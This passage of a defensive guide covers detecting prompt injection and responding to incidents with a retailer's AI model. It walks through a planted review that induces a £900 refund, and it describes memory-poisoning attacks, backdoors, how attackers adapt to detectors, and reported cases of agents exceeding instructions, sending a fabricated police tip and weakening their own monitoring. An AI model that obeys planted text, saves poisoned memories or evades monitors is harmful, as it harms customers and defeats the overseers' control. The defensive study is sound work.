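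The trigger will appear in live conversations once the attacker uses it, but it can be hard to see in averages there too. If 2% of the assistant's 10,000 daily conversations normally end in a wrongly approved refund and the attacker adds five more a day, the rate rises from 2% to 2.05%. A single before-and-after comparison would need about 1.2 million conversations from each period to detect that increase, or four months of traffic after the attack began. The retailer would notice much sooner if it added up refunds by customer, because five large payments a day to the same account would stand out within a week.

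## Detecting manipulation through prompts, documents and memory

Canary prompts can reveal a change that affects every conversation, but a planted instruction may affect only a few. If an attacker hides one in a kettle review, the model file and the system prompt stay the same, and the assistant behaves normally until a search retrieves that review. To notice the attack, the retailer has to monitor what the assistant reads and does in live conversations.

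The weakness arises because a language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of tokens, with no structural barrier between instructions and data (*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, 2026). Researchers have shown that this affects real products. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites a single email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything.

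### One planted instruction, step by step

Suppose an attacker has bought a £900 coffee machine from the retailer, as order 48213, and wants the money back without returning it. The attacker posts a kettle review that contains an instruction to the assistant:

| What happens | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The retailer's website accepts the review and the software indexes it | Screening of new documents |
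| Another customer asks how to descale the kettle, and the search retrieves the review | A classifier that reads retrieved text |
| The model processes the review with the question | A probe on the model's activations |
| The model proposes a £900 refund on order 48213 | A comparison with the customer's request, which didn't mention a refund |
| The refund tool receives the call | A rule that the order must belong to the signed-in customer |
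| The money leaves and the customer reads the reply | Checks on outgoing data, and refund totals for each account |

The customer gets a correct answer about descaling, so they have no reason to complain. The attacker can reword the review until it gets past the checks on text, but the theft always requires a refund on order 48213, so the checks on the refund are harder to avoid.

### Classifiers that read incoming text

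The easiest detector to add is a small classifier that reads each piece of text before the assistant does and scores how likely the text is to contain an injection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 of these classifiers on three test sets. AgentDojo simulates an agent working with banking, office, messaging and travel tools. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and Liu planted attacks in its product names. BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about program code.

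The table shows how many harmless tool outputs some of the classifiers flagged at their normal settings, then how many attacks they found when Liu set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless text:

| Classifier | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | Attacks found, AgentDojo | Attacks found, τ-bench | Attacks found, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
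| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

False alarms add up quickly in an agent because one flagged output can stop a whole task. The detector ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69% of the AgentDojo tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message that only confirmed a password change.

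Detection rates depend heavily on the test set. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 BIPIA examples, which explains its high score on BIPIA. Its training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. It detected 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs, whose training data resembled an agent's tool outputs, did best on both agent tests.

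*INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, similarly found that safety classifiers designed for chat do poorly at detecting instructions planted in an agent's surroundings. The retailer should therefore test a classifier on its own reviews and manuals before relying on a published score. It should also expect gaps, since every classifier except PIGuard missed most of the BIPIA attacks that told the model to do an unrelated but harmless task.

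### Probes on the model's activations

Probes, which can recognise a sleeper agent's trigger from the model's activations, can also look for injections. They cost little to run because the model computes the activations anyway. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, take the activations from one layer just before the model starts its reply and calculate:

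z = w · h + b
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers learned from examples with and without injections. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the model has just read an injection.

Such probes had scored from 0.93 to 0.98, where guessing scores 0.5. Kale and Vishwanath showed that a high score can be misleading. They ignored the activations and still scored between 0.91 and 0.98 using only seven simple facts about each AgentDojo conversation, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. This worked because the test's injections arrived at predictable points and made the tool outputs longer.

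They then retrained the probe with better harmless examples. These included the same conversations without the injection, and harmless notices formatted like attacks. The table gives the median results for six open-weight models, first in applications the probe had trained on and then in new ones:

| Share flagged | Known applications, before | Known applications, after | New applications, before | New applications, after |
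|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation without the injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks that had fooled the agent | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

The last row uses a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal tool outputs from the applications used in training. Most of the improvement from 79% to 95% came from fitting the probe differently, not from the new examples. The new examples reduced the share of plainly worded attacks that the probe flagged in new applications at its normal threshold from 95% to 58%.

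The retailer could train a probe like this because it runs its own model and can record ordinary conversations to use as harmless examples, but it couldn't train one for its hosted translation service.

### Comparing an action with the user's request

Another kind of detector checks whether the user's request justifies each action the model proposes. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes one that intercepts each tool call before it runs and searches the request, the tools' documentation and the results of earlier calls for evidence that supports it.

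Those earlier results may include the planted text, which could mislead the detector too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier in its coding tool that has these results removed and receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Such a classifier would easily flag a £900 refund in a conversation about descaling. But if the customer had asked for a refund and the review had changed only the order number, the classifier couldn't tell whether that number came from a genuine search.

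The classifier works in two stages. A quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about whatever the first has flagged:

| Test set | Measure | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
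| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The real dangerous cases came from overeager agents, not prompt injections, so the 17% figure is only a rough guide to how the classifier would handle a planted instruction. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

Asking a person to approve each action may be worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request for approval during a coding session. 13.6% of them rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, about 5% rejected it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic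 has an interest in the result. Even so, the retailer shouldn't count on an employee who approves hundreds of refunds a day to notice a bad one.

### Rules on tool calls and outgoing data

A fixed rule can be applied without judging anyone's intentions. The refund tool can reject any order that doesn't belong to the signed-in customer, and the website can remove images that load from outside addresses from the assistant's replies. Such a rule blocks every call that breaks it and no others, so its value depends on whether the retailer thought of the right rule.

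Rules have to check the details of a call as well as the name of the tool, because an alarm on every refund would also flag legitimate ones. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* describes the same problem in testing, where a scoring program that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's chosen tool reported a success rate of 21.7%. When the program also checked what the agent had asked the tool to do, the rate for the same recordings was 1.2%.

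For outgoing data, the destination matters most. Claude Code's classifier now checks whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends anything there, and Anthropic designed it never to approve sending secrets outside. In one incident at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases, Anthropic added data-handling rules and more information about the agent's environment, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

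### Alarms at a million requests a day

Injections, like malicious model files, seem rare. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public copy of the web and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The search looked for known phrases, so it would have missed injections with unusual wording. Attacks may be increasing. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

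Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 contain an attack. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. If it also finds 80 of the attacks, only about 7% of its alarms are correct. At three minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 54 hours a day, which is the work of about seven full-time employees.

A cheap first check can reduce this work by selecting which requests a more expensive detector reads. In the table, the cheap check finds 95% of attacks and the costly one finds 90% of those it reads. Each wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests it reads:

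| Arrangement | Costly checks a day | False alarms a day | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector, as above | None | 1,000 | 80 |
| Costly check on every request | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 90 |
| Cheap check, then costly check | About 10,100 | 100 | About 86 |

The combined stages find slightly fewer attacks than the slower check alone, because each stage misses some. But they raise a hundredth as many false alarms, and if each slower check takes one second, daily computing time falls from 278 hours to 2.8.

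Real systems do less well, because harmless text that triggers the first check is more likely than average to trigger the second. In Anthropic's test, the second stage blocked about 5% of the harmless calls that the first had flagged, rather than 1%, which would mean about 470 false alarms in this example instead of 100. The first check's threshold also affects how many outputs reach the second. At the normal threshold in known applications, Kale and Vishwanath's original probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, and the retrained one would send 74,000.

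The false alarm rate must also refer to the right unit. If the assistant reads five passages per request and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of passages, about 5,000 requests a day will trigger a false alarm. The harm from each false alarm depends on how the system responds. When Claude Code blocks a call, the agent usually tries another approach, and the software involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This works for coding, but silently refusing an honest refund request would anger a retailer's customer.

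### Poisoned documents and memories

Some injections last beyond the conversation in which the attacker plants them. Unlike poisoned training data, a poisoned retrieval store or memory does not change the model's weights. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes AgentPoison, an attack that altered fewer than 0.1% of the entries in an agent's store. The agent retrieved a poisoned entry in 81.2% of attempts and did what the attacker wanted in 62.6%.

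An attacker may not need direct access to an agent's memory. In the MINJA attack, ordinary messages induced the agent to save harmful notes itself. The agent saved them in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 76.8%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that the original tests largely used idealised conditions, so rates may be lower in a busy system with many genuine notes.

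Companies have already tried to manipulate assistants' memories for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies had hidden the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Anyone who clicked a button also sent their assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The number of prompts doesn't show how often they worked.

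*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of memory poisoning. With no defence, the models gave the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases. Screening each note before saving it worked fairly well against openly harmful notes, but it often failed when the attacker had split the harmful content among several innocent-looking notes, or when a note mattered only in a particular situation, such as preparing a month-end report.

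A retailer could label every passage and note its model reads with the author, date and origin, so that its software can treat a customer's review differently from the official returns policy. The model may still follow a passage it has been told is "untrusted", so the software that runs the tools should enforce the distinction. For example, it could accept refund conditions only from documents that staff have approved.

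Write permissions determine who can add or change entries. Reviewers shouldn't be able to edit product manuals, and the assistant should save notes only to the current customer's record. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a test of a weaker control, a reminder to the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation. With the reminder, the agent saved fewer malicious rules, especially from images and PDFs. A similar reminder had almost no effect once a malicious rule was in memory, so the retailer should put most of its effort into controlling what gets saved.

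It should also rescreen stored text at intervals. A newer detector may recognise an old attack, and notes saved months apart can be examined together, as the assistant would retrieve them. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security company Forcepoint suggests giving each memory a risk score. The system can then reject a high-risk memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it.

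### When attackers adapt to the detector

The detection rates for classifiers and probes were measured on fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can see which attempts fail and change the next one. Neither Liu nor Kale and Vishwanath tested attackers who adapt in this way, and Liu describes the classifiers' detection rates as upper limits.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives some idea of the difference. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, using techniques it had refined on earlier models:

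| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios breached without probes | Scenarios breached with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 | 11 |

The probes prevented roughly 70% of the successful attacks on the two Opus models but only about 9% of those on Mythos 5. Kale and Vishwanath's probe flagged 95% of successful attacks from a fixed set. Adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap, since the models and probes also differ, but the gap is still a good reason not to expect 95% against a determined attacker.

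Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. When Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, VentureBeat reports, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a public competition, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

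Those attackers had advantages that the retailer can deny to real attackers. The competitors could read the whole conversation, and the automated attacker faced no penalty for failing. Someone who has to post 200 reviews to get one past the detector is likely to attract attention if the retailer limits reviews per account and doesn't reveal which ones it flagged.

### Better detectors or fewer permissions

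Security specialists disagree about whether to focus on improving detectors or on limiting what a manipulated system can do. Recent results favour detectors more than earlier ones did. When Anthropic combined its probes with the action classifier, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 web-browsing scenarios, compared with 11 without them. In a separate evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with the same protection, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic review.

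The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's earlier admission that the problem may never be fully solved. "Solved" is too strong, because zero breaches in 129 scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true breach rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios, and attackers can use different ones.

Supporters of restriction want protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks how information moves through a system. Under this approach, the software could label a conversation as untrusted once the assistant has read a customer's review. It could then block refunds from that conversation whatever the model writes, so rewording the review wouldn't help an attacker.

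The objection is that restrictions also block useful work. Many of the retailer's legitimate refund conversations would include a review, so the retailer would have to handle refunds in a separate session that reads only orders and official policies. Anthropic similarly complains that with sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of the computer, someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

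This objection is stronger for a coding agent, which may need to run almost any command, than for an assistant with two tools. The retailer can describe every legitimate refund in a few rules, and those rules will still work if an attacker defeats the detector. The retailer should therefore restrict the refund tool first. Tool restrictions do less to control what the assistant tells people. A forged returns policy, for example, could get past both these restrictions and a detector that looks for instructions.

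## Investigating an alert and restoring a trusted state

When a detector raises an alarm, the retailer has to stop the harm, find the cause and return the assistant to a trusted state. The longer this takes, the more customers the problem affects.

### How many conversations an incident affects

A simple formula gives a rough figure:

affected conversations = conversations per hour × share affected × hours until containment

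The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, or about 417 an hour. Suppose the retailer needs two hours after detection to read the alert, decide what to do and act. If it detects the problem after one hour, it contains it after three. If it detects the problem after a week, it contains it after 170 hours. The shares in the last two rows are assumptions about how often a search would retrieve the planted text:

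| Cause | Share affected | Detection after one hour | Detection after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | 100% | 1,250 | About 70,800 |
| Forged returns policy | 5% | About 63 | About 3,540 |
| Instruction in a kettle review | 0.2% | 2 or 3 | About 142 |

When detection is quick, most of the exposure comes from the two hours spent deciding and acting. Cutting that time to 30 minutes would halve the first figure to 625 but reduce the one-week figures by only about 1%.

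The count doesn't measure the damage, since a thousand badly worded replies may cost less than three £900 refunds. The share affected can also change during an incident, as it did in Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, so the retailer should redo the calculation once it knows from its logs when the problem began and how it spread.

Detection can take much longer than a week. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and that it went undetected for 72 days, until about 28 September. The article, written by an executive at a security company, also says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an agent breached a government Medicare portal. It presents both incidents as unauthorised actions by agents, not as manipulation by outsiders. But a company that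 deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of the police tip on 17 August, about six weeks before the tip was discovered.

### Stopping the harm before finding the cause

In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI incident can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Saul (2026), who manages incident response for Amazon's cloud customers, suggests a decision tree that covers what the organisation can isolate without breaking its service and the consequences of doing nothing.

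The retailer's plan could start with switching off the refund tool. The assistant would still answer questions, and staff would handle refunds. If the answers were wrong too, staff would take over every conversation. Isolating one server may not be enough, because an agent can act through several connected services, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains. Cancelling the agent's access key is more reliable, but the retailer's inventory shows that both tools use the same service account, so this would also stop order lookups. Giving each tool its own account would prevent that.

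The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends copying evidence before containment, which can conflict with the need for speed. A sensible compromise is to switch off the refund tool immediately, which destroys no evidence, and to copy the memory, retrieval store and settings before clearing or restoring any of them.

The plan also has to name someone who can make these decisions. In the coalition's sample chart, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the work and lawyers advise. If only the head of customer service can approve a shutdown, an attack at 3 a.m. may continue until morning.

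### What the retailer needs to have logged

An investigator can use only the records that the retailer chose to keep before the incident. Most of the records in this table come from the coalition's list:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, session and account | When the problem began and which customers it reached |
| Model hash, system prompt version and settings | Which version of the assistant produced a reply |
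| Customer's message and full reply | Whether someone typed an attack, and how the assistant answered |
| Retrieved passages and memory notes | Whether planted text reached the model |
| Tool calls, including rejected ones, with their details and results | What the assistant did or tried to do |
| Changes to prompts, settings and documents | Who changed what, and when |

The log needs the original reply because the model may answer differently when someone repeats the question. It also needs the text of each retrieved passage, or a link to a stored version, because an attacker can delete a review after it has affected the reply.

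Even a complete log can be useless. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) lists common faults, such as late data, unreliable timestamps and summaries that leave out the details. US federal agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Until May 2026, the standard for priority logs was 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper storage, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. Storage would not cost the retailer much, since a year of logs would take up about 180 gigabytes if each conversation and its passages take up 50 kilobytes.

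The risk to privacy is greater. Customers type addresses, complaints and sometimes health problems into the chat, so the log contains the same kind of personal details that the retailer removed from its training data. Masking those details helps, but it can also destroy evidence. For example, software that masks every order number would erase the unusual order reference that triggers a refund backdoor.

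The retailer could use a masked copy for daily monitoring and keep an encrypted full copy that can be opened only if two people approve. It should also set a date for deleting the full copy and decide when an investigation can delay the deletion. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, which summarises incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026, advises companies to work out before an incident how to keep evidence while following privacy rules.

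### Keeping logs and monitors out of the assistant's reach

If the assistant could edit its own log, a planted instruction could make it issue a refund and then delete the record. If it could change the monitor's settings, it could prevent the alarm. The October practices therefore say that agents should have no access to logs or monitoring. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

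The refund tool and the payment provider should each write their own records, in storage that the assistant's account can't change. TechRadar recommends treating an agent's description of its actions as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence. If the assistant reports one refund and the payment provider has recorded five, the retailer should rely on the payment provider's record.

If investigators use a language model to summarise thousands of conversations, an instruction planted in the log could mislead that model too. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests running such tools in isolation. A person should then check the important facts against the original records.

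### From the cheapest check to the most expensive

The retailer can look for the cause in roughly this order:

| Check | Remedy if it finds the cause |
|---|---|
| **Configuration:** compare the settings, tools and permissions with the approved ones | Revert the change |
| **System prompt:** compare it with the approved version | Revert to that version |
| **Supplier update:** read notices and compare canary answers from before and after | Return to the earlier version if the supplier still offers it, or change supplier |
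| **Retrieval store and memory:** read the passages and notes behind the bad replies | Remove the planted text or restore a snapshot |
| **Model hash:** compare the live file with the approved copy | Replace the file and rebuild the server |
| **Training data:** search for examples that teach the bad behaviour | Return to an earlier model, then retrain |

Comparing hashes takes minutes, so the retailer could do it sooner. It comes late in this list because the servers already check the model's hash whenever they load it, so a replaced file is less likely than an edited prompt or a planted document.

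The retailer shouldn't stop at the first change it finds, because someone may have edited the prompt for good reasons on the day the trouble began. To test a suspected cause, it can replay a logged conversation on a separate copy of the assistant with a dummy refund tool, changing one part at a time. If the copy approves the refund in 14 of 20 replays with the kettle review and in none of 20 without it, the review is almost certainly involved, because a difference that large would be extremely unlikely by chance. Rarer faults need more replays. If a fault appears in only 2% of replays, the retailer would need about 150 in a row without it to be reasonably confident that a change had fixed it.

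Each remedy can leave part of the problem in place or create more work. Reverting the system prompt doesn't lock out an attacker who still has the administrator's password. Deleting the review doesn't delete notes that the assistant saved after reading it. Restoring a three-week-old snapshot of the retrieval store brings back old prices and policies, so staff have to reapply the legitimate changes. The snapshot must also be older than the attack, which the retailer can confirm only if its logs go back far enough.

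### Retraining and its alternatives

Poisoned training data is the hardest cause to fix. Each training example slightly changes many of the same weights, so the retailer can't delete the bad examples from the finished model. It has to find the poisoned conversations, train a new version, test it for triggers, record a new baseline and approve the release. Fine-tuning on 5,000 conversations may take only hours, but the other steps can take days or weeks.

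If the poison arrived in the third set of conversations, the retailer can restart from version 2 of its model and a clean snapshot of the data. If Base-8B contains the poison, the retailer needs a different base model because it doesn't have the data to retrain Base-8B. The developer of a base model has far more work to repeat than the retailer, because pretraining can use tens of thousands of times as much text as 5,000 conversations.

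Further training on correct behaviour can weaken a known backdoor without starting again, as it did in Souly and colleagues' tests. After a successful investigation, the retailer would know which behaviour to train against. But this training counteracts only that behaviour, not everything the poisoned examples taught, and it could make a backdoor harder to detect, as in the sleeper agents study. It is therefore reasonable as a temporary measure while the refund tool is off, but a poor substitute for retraining.

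Training many small models on separate parts of the data, as in the voting defence, makes it easier to remove known bad examples. If the retailer's message-sorting classifier consists of 50 such models, removing one bad conversation means retraining only one of them. The benefit shrinks as the number of bad conversations grows, and removing 50 of them, spread at random, would mean retraining about 32 of the 50 models.

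### Finding other systems with the same component

Systems other than the assistant may also be affected. The retailer can use lineage records to identify other models descended from a compromised one, but it should also search its inventory for systems that share the document store, service account, supplier or contractor. The UK government asks organisations to record how their assets depend on one another, and those records make this search possible.

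In the kettle case, the search might find that the tool for drafting product descriptions reads the same reviews. That tool can't issue refunds, but the planted instruction could still affect its text. If a contractor poisoned conversations instead, the retailer would also have to check the message-sorting classifier, which learned from the same data. Until it finishes the check, the retailer should pause any system that can spend money or send data out, and add the conversations those systems handled to its estimate of the exposure.

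### Returning to service

The October practices recommend three steps before restarting an agent: rebuilding it from verified copies, checking that the monitors and shutdown controls work, and replaying the incident to confirm that the new controls would catch it. The retailer can then send 5% of conversations to the restored assistant and leave the rest to staff. Any problem the retailer missed would then affect at most about 21 conversations an hour instead of 417.

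The UK government's code requires organisations to write and test their incident and recovery plans. A rehearsal would also show whether two hours is a realistic estimate of how long the retailer needs to contain an attack.

### Who has to report an incident, and when

Most reporting duties depend on what an incident affected and who runs the system, not on whether it involved AI. These are some of the main rules in force in December 2026:

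| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices on the EU market | Early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, followed by a final report |
| EU GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| EU NIS2 | Operators of essential and important services | Early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice |
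| US HIPAA | Healthcare providers and health insurers, for breaches of health data | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at most |
| US state breach laws | Organisations that hold residents' personal data | Varies by state |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules began on 11 September 2026. The final report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notice, and the final report on a flaw that attackers are exploiting is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*.

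Software that people use only through a browser is not itself a covered product, as Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains. The assistant on the retailer's website is therefore probably outside the act, but a shopping app that relied on it could be covered. If the assistant revealed EU customers' orders to an attacker, the GDPR deadline would be more pressing.

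Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* says that the reporting period under the Cyber Resilience Act starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that a reportable event has occurred, and that the manufacturer must make this assessment as soon as possible. An unexplained alarm therefore doesn't start the period, but the first report may still be due long before anyone knows the cause.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Such incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental-rights law, according to DLA Piper (2025). The European Commission had expected the duty to apply from August 2026, but the high-risk rules have been postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models still apply, according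 to the National Law Review.

A 2022 US law, CIRCIA, will require critical-infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours once CISA's detailed rule takes effect. The October practices are voluntary, and their definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. NIST's draft definition of an attack on AI does include prompt injection and data poisoning (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). NIST plans to cover such attacks in its main incident-response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.
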